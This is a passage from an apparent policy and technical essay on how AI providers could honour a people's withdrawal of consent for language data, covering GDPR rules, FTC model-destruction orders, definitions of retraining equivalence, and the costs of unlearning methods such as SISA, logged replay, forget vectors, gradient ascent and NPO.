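The Council's text also has a rule for sensitive data that remains in a training set or model by accident. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The GDPR's sensitive categories include ethnic origin and religious belief, so the rule could apply to much of the information about members on a community's web pages. A provider of open weights would struggle to comply, because publishing the weights gives third parties whatever data they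 contain.

### Orders to destroy a model

A European regulator can order an organisation to erase a whole model, but only after finding an infringement. The EDPB lists this as an option where erasing only the unlawful part of the dataset is not possible and erasing the model would be proportionate. A speaker's withdrawal of valid consent after lawful training does not establish an infringement, although a provider that then ignores her rights may commit one.

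In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and a law on children's online privacy, has made companies destroy several models. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company gives up what it gained from data it should not have had.

The Everalbum case is the closest to a withdrawal of consent. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them. The FTC's 2021 order required the company to delete these photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

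In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to a similar order and paid a $1.5 million penalty over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The table compares these orders with later ones and with a copyright settlement.

| Case | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Delete photos from closed accounts and face data made without consent | Destroy those developed with users' biometric information |
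| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Delete children's data collected without parental consent | Destroy those developed with that data |
| Ring, 2023 | Delete customers' videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully | Destroy those derived from the videos |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Delete certain voice recordings and location data | No destruction, but no further training on data that users had asked to delete |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Delete images from its facial recognition system, and tell third parties to do so | Destroy those developed with the images, and tell third parties to do so |
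| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Destroy files downloaded from pirate libraries | Unaffected |

Because the orders used the words "in whole or in part", the FTC did not need to separate one person's influence from another's by working out which weights a customer's photo had changed. Companies had to delete the whole model, including what it had learned from everyone else. A company can more easily accept that loss for a face recogniser or a diet app than for a general language model, which none of these orders concerned.

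Everalbum and WW had to confirm the destruction to the FTC in writing. The FTC could also demand further reports under penalty of perjury, inspect records and interview employees, but it did not require a technical test. A written statement is better evidence of destruction than of unlearning, because an engineer can truthfully state that a file no longer exists without judging how much the deleted data still affects a remaining model. But the statement is reliable only if the company knows about every copy, and the customers whose photos were used to train the model had no part in checking it.

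The Alexa order concerned transcripts of children's speech that Amazon had kept after parents asked it to delete the data. The order barred future training on such data but did not apply to existing models. It therefore treated deletion requests much as Article 7(3) treats withdrawal, affecting only later use of the data.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was a class action by authors over the training of the Claude models. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on their books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. Because the judge had ruled that training was fair use, the authors had little basis for demanding that Anthropic destroy a model. In the FTC cases, by contrast, the wrongdoing included how the company had obtained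 or used the data it built the model from.

If a court considered only the scraping of the Algonquian dictionary wrongful, the team might have to delete its files but could keep its translation models. There would be a case for destroying the models if the court also considered it wrongful to use the examples for machine translation against the community's wishes.

### Whether a filter would be enough

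A provider that wants to avoid retraining will usually prefer suppression, which stops a model from producing certain content but may leave the training influence in place. The simplest form is a filter that checks the model's answers for a person's name. Recent scholarship suggests that regulators would not accept suppression as erasure. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad conclude in *Forget Me Not?* (2026) that suppression and approximate unlearning, which alters a trained model without retraining it, are often too imprecise to fully meet strict standards such as the GDPR's right to erasure. Grasshoff and colleagues see filters as an emergency measure at most, for when everything else is disproportionate, because the data stays in the model and users have found ways around filters.

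The EDPB lists filters among the measures that can help a provider show that its legitimate interests outweigh a person's rights. A filter is weaker support for a claim that the model is anonymous, even if it stops anyone from obtaining the data through queries. The board's test includes the means available to the provider, and a provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the filter off. The claim is weaker still for open weights, because users can run the model without the filter.

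The Council's rule on sensitive data would be more lenient, since it accepts suppression where deletion is technically impossible. Retraining without the data is nearly always possible if the provider has kept the rest of the dataset, but it is expensive. If regulators treated great expense as impossibility, as CNIL's advice on retraining might encourage, suppression could become the normal response to requests to delete such data.

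Hutson and colleagues favour matching the remedy to the seriousness of the violation, from targeted unlearning to destruction of the model. This makes sense for punishing companies but fits withdrawal less well. A person who withdraws consent may not be accusing the provider of a violation, so she would tend to get the mildest remedy.

### What a people could use

Data protection law allows a narrower range of parties to act than peoples demand when they withdraw consent. The GDPR gives rights only to individuals, so a nation's council cannot withdraw consent for its members, though members can authorise certain non-profit bodies to complain on their behalf. Had the GDPR applied to the Algonquian dictionary, the joint letter from the organisations and editors would have counted as a request from the recorded speakers only if those speakers had authorised it. A single speaker, however, could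 have acted without the organisations' agreement.

The law also covers only part of the material. A recording of a speaker's voice and a story about her childhood are personal data, but a verb table, a plant remedy or an example sentence about a man who saw a bear does not relate to an identifiable person. A provider could remove all the personal data from the dictionary and keep nearly everything that makes it valuable for machine translation.

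The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules for it. An archive of elders' recordings may therefore lose GDPR protection as each speaker dies, while the community's interest in it grows. The speaker's family or nation could not then use the GDPR to demand that a provider erase copies it already had.

The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever the people in the data live. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Sámi people in Sweden and Finland can clearly rely on it. A Cree speaker in Canada could use it against a company in Paris, but probably not against a Canadian laboratory that works only in Canada.

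The GDPR gives individuals a form of accountability that the Indigenous principles only imply. An organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a regulator can demand evidence of erasure. It must also tell the person what it has done about her request, normally within a month. But she has no general right to inspect the evidence, and the organisation need not inform a community that is not a party to the request.

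## What "removed from the model" can mean

A provider that promises to remove a community's data from a model may mean deleting a folder, adding a filter or repeating months of training. These have very different effects, so a community that withdraws its data needs to know which one the provider is offering.

Suppose that a nation has put a dictionary online with 20,000 example sentences and their English translations, and that other websites, including language courses and a digitised thesis, quote half of the sentences. The sentences include 300 phrases from ceremonies, which the nation now regards as too sacred to publish. A provider has crawled all these sites and trained a general language model on them. The model can recite some of the sentences and translate simple new ones into the nation's language. The nation then withdraws its consent.

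### Seven meanings

The provider could do any of seven things and call it removal. Each entry states what would count as having done it.

1. Ending further collection and use. The provider's crawler no longer visits the dictionary, and the provider does not train on the sentences, share them or sell them.
2. Deleting stored copies. No copy remains in the raw crawl, the cleaned dataset, the tokenised files or the backups.
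3. Leaving the data out of the next model. The provider has trained a new model without the sentences, and did not start from weights that they had helped to shape.
4. Suppression. Users cannot get the listed content out of the model, even if they rephrase the request or try to trick it.
5. Retraining equivalence. Nobody can tell the changed model from one trained without the forget set, within a tolerance that the provider has stated.
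6. Removing a body of knowledge, whatever its source. The model does no better on the subject than a model trained without any text that teaches it.
7. Taking the model out of use. The provider has shut down the service and destroyed the weights, including checkpoints and any models built from them.

The list isn't ordered from weak to strong, because a provider could do one of these things without doing another. It could destroy the model but keep the dictionary to train the next one. It could also keep selling the model after deleting every copy of the dictionary.

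### Measures that leave the current model alone

Stopping collection, deleting copies and leaving the dictionary out of the next model would not change the model that people use today. Chris Castle, who runs a research hub on unlearning, gives musicians the same warning about promises that cover only future training, according to Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*

Deleting the copies too early can make later steps harder, because the provider needs the sentences in order to search for quotations of them, work out how to change the weights and test the result. It should delete its own files last, or borrow the nation's copy.

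Leaving data out of the next model is difficult even for a careful developer, because other sources may quote it. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. *Apertus* (2025) explains that when a website blocks AI crawlers, the team also removes that site's pages from all earlier crawls back to 2013. This would remove the dictionary's own pages, but not the thesis or the language courses that quote it.

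The team applied the same rule to the next version, but did not train it from scratch. They started from the weights of Apertus 1.0 and continued training on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). If a site opted out between the two versions, its text would be missing from the new data, but its influence could remain in the inherited weights.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this inheritance matters. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that information about a removed class of images was often still recoverable from inside the model, even after retraining from a pretrained checkpoint. A provider that says it has left the dictionary out of a new model should therefore also say which weights training started from.

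### Removing data and controlling outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes five mismatches between what people expect of unlearning and what the methods do. All five apply to the dictionary.

- A filter that blocks the 300 ceremonial phrases does not remove them from the weights.
- Retraining without the dictionary does not guarantee that the model will never produce one of its sentences, because the model generalises from the texts that remain.
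- A model is not the same as its outputs. A user can supply part of the missing information in a prompt, and the model may fill in the rest.
- Control over outputs is not control over their use. A translation that helps a learner could also end up on a souvenir.
- Both removal and suppression can damage things that nobody meant to target, such as everyday greetings that share words with the ceremonies.

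Suppression can also conflict with deletion. Bogen and colleagues point out that a system may need to keep the information it is supposed to block, so that a filter can recognise it. The nation might have to let the provider hold a list of its sacred phrases so that the system can avoid revealing them to others.

Bogen and colleagues think that suppression may not be a relevant remedy when lack of consent is the main complaint. That seems right for the ordinary sentences, since the nation objects to the provider using them and a filter lets the use continue. But the nation does not want outsiders to read the ceremonial phrases at all, wherever the model learned them, so for those it may want both removal and a filter.

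### The formal definition of retraining equivalence

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) formally define exact and approximate unlearning in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, here the dictionary's sentences. The retain set, D ∖ F, is everything in D that is not in F.

Training software usually picks the starting weights and the order of the texts at random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The definitions therefore compare distributions, meaning all the models a procedure might produce and how likely each is. Let T be a reference model trained from scratch on D ∖ F. Let U be the model an unlearning procedure produces by using F to change the original model's weights. L(T) and L(U) are their distributions.

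A procedure achieves exact unlearning if, for every D and every F within it,

L(U) = L(T)

Retraining from scratch on D ∖ F meets this condition automatically. For approximate unlearning, the two distributions only need to be close:

Dist(L(U), L(T)) ≤ τ

Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between distributions, and τ (tau) is the largest distance allowed. Dist can compare the models' weights or their answers to selected prompts. A provider that claims approximate unlearning without naming both Dist and τ has not said how close it came.

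A common version, called (ε, δ)-unlearning, borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models, two conditions must hold:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T ∈ S] + δ

Pr[T ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Pr[U ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model belongs to S, and e is the constant, about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

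Let S be the set of models that complete a certain ceremonial phrase, and suppose that 2% of reference models do so. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the probability that the unlearned model completes the phrase is at most 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 3.2%. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the limit rises to about 41%, which would do little to reassure the nation.

The second condition prevents the provider from removing too much. Suppose 90% of reference models could translate a common greeting because other texts teach it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearned model must have at least an 80.5% probability of being able to translate it, so a model that refuses every question about the language would fail this condition.

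### Should only this count as unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for retraining equivalence, exact or approximate. Their argument has five premises.

1. Machine unlearning began as a way to delete data. Someone specifies a forget set, and the developer removes its training influence.
2. This goal has a fixed baseline, the model retrained without the forget set. Once the forget set and the measure of distance are settled, success does not depend on what anyone would like the model to say.
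3. Most other goals that researchers call unlearning depend on a policy. If a model must forget how to make bombs, someone has to decide how much chemistry goes too. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.
4. A model can meet such a policy while the training influence remains. Paraphrased questions or a little further training often bring back supposedly forgotten content, and a skill can survive even if the model never recites the data.
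5. When different goals share a name, researchers use the same tests for all of them. A model that refuses to answer then scores well, although the retrained model might have answered some of the questions correctly.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the other goals need other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, and that anyone who claims to have achieved unlearning should compare the result with a reference model.

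The fourth and fifth premises are convincing, but the second and third differ less than they appear to. Somebody has to choose the forget set, and that choice can be as contestable as any policy. In the dictionary's case, the set could contain only the nation's own pages, or also exact quotations elsewhere, or close paraphrases as well. Bogen and colleagues describe such boundaries as difficult and sometimes arbitrary. Yoon and colleagues could correctly reply that success has a clear test once the boundary is drawn, but the nation's main disagreement with the provider may be about where to draw it.

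Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary either. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make nearly the same distinction but use "unlearning" the other way round. They call removing given examples "untraining" and removing a whole concept or behaviour "unlearning". A provider that reports having "unlearned" the dictionary could mean either, so the nation would do better to ask which reference model the provider means.

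Yoon and colleagues discuss five opposing views. One is that blocking unsafe answers or removing facts about a person also makes a model forget, and often works at scale without access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues agree that this work is valuable and object only to the shared name, because it suggests a guarantee that the methods do not give.

Another view is that data has been sufficiently removed if the model is blocked from revealing it, since exposure is usually the main risk. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the goal is only to control outputs. It fails where users can undo the block, or where someone is entitled to have the data's influence removed, such as a nation that objects to any use of its sentences.

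A more practical objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request. Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal stays the same even if retraining is too expensive. A developer can instead compare the resulting model with a stand-in, such as a checkpoint from before the data was added or a smaller model retrained without it, and should state what that comparison cannot show. If no stand-in exists, the developer should make a weaker claim about removal.

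Critics also question whether the retrained model is the right target. It may invent answers where it lacks information, and it may still give the "forgotten" answer because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. Yoon and colleagues regard both as expected results of removing a dataset. They argue that people who want the model to withhold even what it learned from authorised sources are asking for a policy on its output rather than the removal of data. This reply is consistent, but it means that a model could meet the standard of retraining equivalence and still contain the nation's sacred phrases.

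The last proposal is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier has its own guarantee and baseline.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained models on the same stages of data in different orders, then applied methods that use only the forget set to adjust the weights. The resulting loss of accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 20% depending on the order. A method that ignores the training history therefore cannot reach retraining equivalence in every case. This counts against certain methods that need less computation than retraining, but not against retraining itself.

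### The sentences on other sites

If the provider retrains from scratch with a forget set of only the dictionary's own pages, the new model meets the definition exactly. But it has still trained on the 10,000 sentences that other sites quote, including any ceremonial phrases among them.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much text models can still reproduce after it is removed from their training data. They trained models and collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish word for word given the first half. They then removed these sequences from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences when only exact matches were removed, and about 1% when partial matches were removed too. Many of the surviving completions came from near-copies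 or shorter fragments in the remaining data, and others from predictable patterns such as counting.

The original models had already memorised the sequences in that experiment, so the 40% figure does not predict the result for the whole dictionary. But it suggests that the nation should request a search for partial matches, because an exact search would miss a quotation with modernised spelling.

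A model can also learn content from copies in another form. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because the training data includes people's own photographs of him. Similarly, a blogger's description of a ceremony might teach a model a phrase that the blogger never quoted exactly.

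How much the retrained model changes depends on what it can still learn from the remaining texts. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. Suppose models complete a widely quoted proverb in 90% of runs when trained with the dictionary and 85% when trained without it. The score is 0.05, and removing the dictionary's copy changes almost nothing. For a sentence that appears nowhere else, the figures might be 90% and 2%, a score of 0.88, and the retrained model will almost never complete it.

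A provider could therefore come close to retraining equivalence for the quoted sentences while barely changing the model. If the nation wants the proverb removed, it needs a larger forget set or a different goal.

That different goal is to remove a body of knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues define it using S-full, the complete set of training examples that show a concept. The unlearned model should match one trained on D without S-full, even if the developer has only a sample of those examples. If the sample contains every example, the goal is the same as retraining equivalence for that set.

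However, the 300 phrases do not determine which concept to remove. They could stand for this nation's ceremonies, for religious speech in general or for the whole language. If the provider chose the language, it would also have to remove the influence of lawful texts whose owners have not withdrawn consent, such as those of a novelist who writes in the language, a bilingual newspaper and a neighbouring people that wants its stories in the model.

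The provider could instead remove only the passages that contain the ceremonial phrases and keep the rest of each page. The thesis could then stay in the training data without its sacred quotations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a similar technique to keep medical ability out of models while preserving their ability in biology. It filters individual tokens because removing whole documents would discard much harmless text to catch short passages.

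### Translation as a derived capability

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill, such as translation, that goes beyond the examples in the forget set but plausibly comes from that set or its interaction with other data. Their main example is a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to maths problems. A developer could make the trained model refuse those problems, but it might keep its general improvement at maths.

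Retraining equivalence requires an unlearned model to keep the ability to translate into the language if a model trained without the dictionary would have learned it from other texts, and to lose the ability otherwise. A provider that removes the sentences but deliberately preserves translation that depended on them has not met this standard.

Leaving material out of training can reduce a skill without eliminating it. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The released model thus achieved about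 five-sixths of the improvement without the removed material, perhaps because general programming skill carries over to hacking.

Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so K3.1 Pro may have inherited something from cyberattack material in K3's training. This makes it an imperfect test of leaving data out. The comparison with a small language is also imperfect, because models train on enormous amounts of code, while the dictionary might be the main source for its language and translation could fail without it.

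The nation cannot know in advance which of these would happen. If other texts are enough to support translation, a model fully retrained without the nation's texts will still be able to translate the language, which the nation may have wanted to prevent. The nation could ask the provider to suppress translation into the language, but that would also affect speakers who want the tool. Removing the ability itself may not have a clear definition. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a general capability can arise from many different examples, so there may be no natural set of data to leave out.

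### Taking the model out of use

Destroying the model, as the FTC made Everalbum do, removes the need to work out what it learned from whom. But a company may also have to account for licensed copies and derived models. Clarifai, a facial recognition company, received nearly three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. In April 2026 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It is unknown whether those models survive elsewhere through licensing or derived models, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

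In the dictionary's case, the remedy is more proportionate for a translation model that a laboratory built mainly from the sentences than for a general model. The provider cannot apply the remedy to open weights that others have already downloaded, because it cannot recall those copies.

### Matching the demands to the meanings

The table lists the six demands that peoples could make when they withdraw consent and, for each, the measure that would satisfy it with the least change to the provider's models.

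| Demand | Weakest meaning that satisfies it | For the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The people decides who speaks for it | None of the seven, since this is a matter of procedure | The provider accepts the request from the institution that the nation has chosen |
| The withdrawal covers data from and about the people, wherever it is | Deleting stored copies, for the files that the provider holds | The provider also searches for the 10,000 quoted sentences, and other holders must delete their own copies |
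| It covers what the provider has made from the data | Deleting stored copies for datasets, and retraining equivalence for models that stay in use | The forget set includes the quotations, and a model built mainly from the dictionary goes out of use |
| The provider returns the data and deletes its own copies | Deleting stored copies, after returning them | The nation receives the sentences with their translations and notes |
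| The people controls later use | Ending further collection and use, and leaving the data out of the next model. Suppression if the people refuses only certain outputs | The next model does not start from weights that the dictionary shaped, and a filter blocks the ceremonial phrases |
| The provider shows that it has done all this | None of the seven, since each needs its own evidence | Deletion records cover the files but say nothing about translation ability |

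## How unlearning methods work and what they cost

Retraining without the forget set meets retraining equivalence, but most unlearning research aims to avoid the expense. Some methods prepare the model during its original training so that retraining takes less compute, while others adjust the finished model to bring it close to the reference model.

### The price of training again

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN relays a clarification that the figure covers the later training phases as well as pretraining.

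Suppose a provider has to repeat a training run of 10^26 operations on AI chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

70 million chip-hours × $2 = $140 million

The chip speed and rental price are both assumptions, and chips half as fast would double the estimated cost. With 50,000 such chips, the run would take about two months. The estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and safety testing.

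Smaller models cost far less to retrain. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 10^24 operations, or $1.5 million at the same rates. Fine-tuning can be even cheaper. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) reports fine-tuning a model of about a billion weights on 4,000 questions and answers in 29 minutes on one graphics card, which would cost about a dollar at $2 an hour. A university's translation model, like those trained on the Algonquian dictionary, is probably nearer the low end of this range. CNIL's description of retraining as very costly fits a frontier model much better.

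Providers also train new models regularly. If a withdrawal can wait for the next model trained from scratch, honouring it requires little beyond finding and removing the texts, but the old model stays in use until then.

### Dividing the data before training

The best-known way to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method from 2021. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) summarises how it works.

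1. The developer divides the training data into parts called shards, say 20 of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so no model sees another shard's data.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, the system combines the outputs of all 20 models, for instance by a vote.
5. To remove a record, the developer takes the one model that saw it, goes back to the last checkpoint before the record's slice, and retrains from there without the record.

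The other 19 models were not trained on the record and need no change. If training the whole system cost $140 million, removing one record would cost at most $7 million.

A collective request largely eliminates this saving. Suppose a community withdraws 100 records that the developer has spread at random over the 20 shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)^100, or about 0.6%, so the request affects 19.9 of the 20 shards on average, and the developer has to retrain almost everything. If the developer had put all the community's records in one shard, it would have to retrain only that shard's model.

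To group records by community, the developer must know whose data it has before training. Otherwise, copies of the nation's dictionary sentences on other sites would end up in whichever shards contained those sites.

Grouping can also make the system worse at the language, because only one of the 20 models would have learned it from the dictionary, and in a simple vote the other 19 could outvote it. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues point out that, even without grouping, SISA needs a lot of storage, the developer must run every model for each answer, and each model may perform worse because it learns from only a small part of the data. These drawbacks are serious for a large language model. More recent designs confine removable data to small modules attached to one shared model.

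### Replaying a logged run

A developer can also keep a single model and record its training precisely enough to run it again with certain texts blanked out. Abdullah X built a system that does this. The developer must plan for it before training, because the system needs five things:

- a log of which texts went into each small batch, and in what order
- the random seed and step size for each batch, and the points at which the software updated the weights
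- a checkpoint from before the first appearance of the forget set, including the running averages that training carries from step to step
- the retain set
- the same software and hardware set-up.

When the developer receives a request, it finds the first update that any of the withdrawn texts affected, loads the last checkpoint before that update and repeats the logged run from there. The software replaces each withdrawn text with a dummy text that has no effect on the weights. The log identifies texts only by number, so the developer can delete the withdrawn texts from its training store before the replay starts. Most other methods need to use those texts one more time. The log can still be sensitive if the numbers reveal whose texts they were.

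Abdullah X tested replay on three open models, Pythia 160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 2.8B, named for their approximate numbers of weights. In each test, the replay exactly matched a separate run in which the software had ignored the withdrawn texts. When a random 5% of the texts were removed for the largest model, all 2,775,208,960 weights were identical in the two runs.

This is strong evidence that replay can be exact, but under easier conditions than a frontier provider faces. Each run used a single chip and continued training a finished model, whereas frontier pretraining starts from scratch and uses thousands of chips. The two runs also shared much of their code, so a mistake in that code could go undetected when comparing them.

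"The same run without the text" can also mean more than one thing. In the earlier example with two weights, training without text A ended at 0.513 and 0.223. That calculation left text A's place in the batch empty, so text B still contributed only half of its push. If the software had averaged over only the remaining text, text B would have contributed its whole push, and the weights would have ended at 0.496 and 0.216. Text A has no influence on either result. Abdullah X's system leaves the place empty. On the smallest model, repacking the remaining texts into full batches gave different weights in all four tests. A provider that claims an exact match should say which version of the run it matched.

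The log is small, at 4.1 megabytes for Pythia 2.8B, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The main burden is computing time, which depends on where the withdrawn texts lie. If m texts lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, they divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. The developer can skip only the stretch before the first text, and so has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run, even with a checkpoint saved just before that text.

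The table applies this formula and the SISA calculation to the $140 million run. It excludes the savings from slices, which shrink as more records fall in each shard.

| Records withdrawn, spread at random | Models to retrain, out of 20 | Cost with SISA | Share of the run to replay | Cost of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $7 million | 50% | $70 million |
| 10 | 8 | $56 million | 91% | $127 million |
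| 100 | 19.9 | $139 million | 99% | $139 million |

The measured times fit this pattern. Replaying the Pythia 2.8B run without a random 5% of its texts took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. When the withdrawn texts all came late in the smallest model's run, the developer had to repeat only 41% of the steps.

Replay would take almost as much compute as full retraining if the 20,000 dictionary sentences were scattered through a web crawl. It would take much less if the provider had used the dictionary only in a final fine-tuning phase, because replay could start from the checkpoint before that phase.

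### Subtracting the effect of the data

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint without repeating the run. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, train it briefly on the forget set alone, and record how the weights change. They call this change the forget vector and subtract a multiple of it from the final model:

θ_new = θ_final − α(θ_1 − θ_0)

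Here θ_0 is the checkpoint's weights, θ_1 is the same weights after training on the forget set, and α is the strength of the subtraction. The developer can also add a similar vector calculated from a sample of the retain set. The amount of computation depends on the size of the forget set, so it stays small even if the original training run was very large.

The method aims at retraining equivalence but can only approximate it. The forget vector measures how the forget set changes the checkpoint, but not how later training built on that change. Subtracting text A's recorded share one step late in the two-weight example has the same weakness.

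Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on models with about 1, 7 and 8 billion weights. In one test, they trained models on false information about well-known people and other entities, then tried to undo the effect. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64.8% of the questions correctly without the false documents and 44.3% after training on them. Subtracting the forget vector brought it back to 64.0%. On OLMo 2 7B, the false documents cut accuracy from 49.8% to 37.6%, and the method restored it to 45.7% even with a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier.

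Another test removed information about 20 of 200 invented authors from OLMo 2 7B. A second AI system compared the changed model's answers about these 20 with the true answer, several wrong ones and the answer of a reference model that had never been trained on the information. It picked the reference model's answer as the closest match for at most 45% of the questions. The changed model had often lost the facts without behaving like the reference model. The nation might not care which wrong answer a model gives, but a provider could not use this evidence to claim that unlearning is equivalent to retraining without the data.

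The models in these tests were trained on the forget set in a separate stage after the main pretraining, so the tests do not show how well the method would remove sentences scattered through a web crawl. The provider must also train on the withdrawn texts once more to calculate the vector, so a people that has ended all use of its data would have to permit this last use.

### Training in reverse

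Other methods need no old checkpoint and change the finished model directly. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, show that most methods of this kind share one form. The developer adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, L_retain falls as it gets better at other text, and λ sets the balance between them.

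These methods are popular because they are cheap. One pass over a 300,000-token dictionary with the larger Olmo 3 model takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, or less than three minutes on one chip at the assumed speed. Ten passes, with an equal amount of other text mixed in, would cost under $2, compared with $1.5 million for retraining.

**Gradient ascent** is the oldest of the three main approaches. Ordinary training makes the forget set's text more probable, and gradient ascent makes it less probable by reversing the direction of each step. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give its objective as

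L_GA = average over F of log π(y | x)

where F is the forget set and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after text x. The aim is retraining equivalence, but the formula includes nothing about the reference model and no natural stopping point.

The two-weight model shows how reversing training steps can go wrong. After training on texts A, B and C, its weights are 0.534 and 0.274, and its prediction for text A is 0.418 too low. One reversed step on text A, with the usual step size, moves the weights to 0.492 and 0.190, already past the 0.513 and 0.223 of the model trained without text A. Each further step makes the error on text A 1.5 times larger, which makes the next step larger. After ten steps, the error is 24, and the prediction for text B, which nobody asked to remove, has fallen to −17.6, far below its target of 1.0.

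A step half as large would have ended close to the right weights, at 0.513 and 0.232. But a developer could learn this only by comparing the result with the reference model, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

The retain term limits the damage. The developer can train on retained text in the usual way, or penalise the model when its predictions on that text diverge from the original model's. The two parts of the objective can still require opposite changes to the same weights. Ren and colleagues describe several methods for reducing this conflict, such as freezing the weights that matter most for other tasks.

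**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, appeared in 2024 as a remedy for runaway steps. It replaces the forget term with

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average over F of log σ(−β log(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)))

where π_0 is the original model's probability for the same text, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The formula is easier to understand through its effect on each step. Let r be π/π_0, the text's present probability as a fraction of its original one. NPO takes the gradient ascent step and multiplies it by

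2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the factor are both 1, so the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. The steps shrink as the text becomes less probable, so the model breaks down much more slowly than under gradient ascent. With β close to zero, the factor stays near 1 and the method behaves almost like gradient ascent.

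Ren and colleagues class NPO and gradient ascent as methods intended for removal, so both aim at retraining equivalence. But NPO starts from the original model and only lowers probabilities, without aiming for those the reference model would give. The probability of the widely quoted proverb, which 85% of models would complete even if trained without the dictionary, should barely change, but NPO would lower it along with everything else in the forget set. Ren and colleagues also discuss recent findings that many methods intended for removal behave like suppression in practice.

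**Representation misdirection**, also from 2024, changes what happens inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The developer chooses one layer and a random direction u, and trains the model to minimise

L_RMU = average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over R of ‖h(x) − h_0(x)‖²

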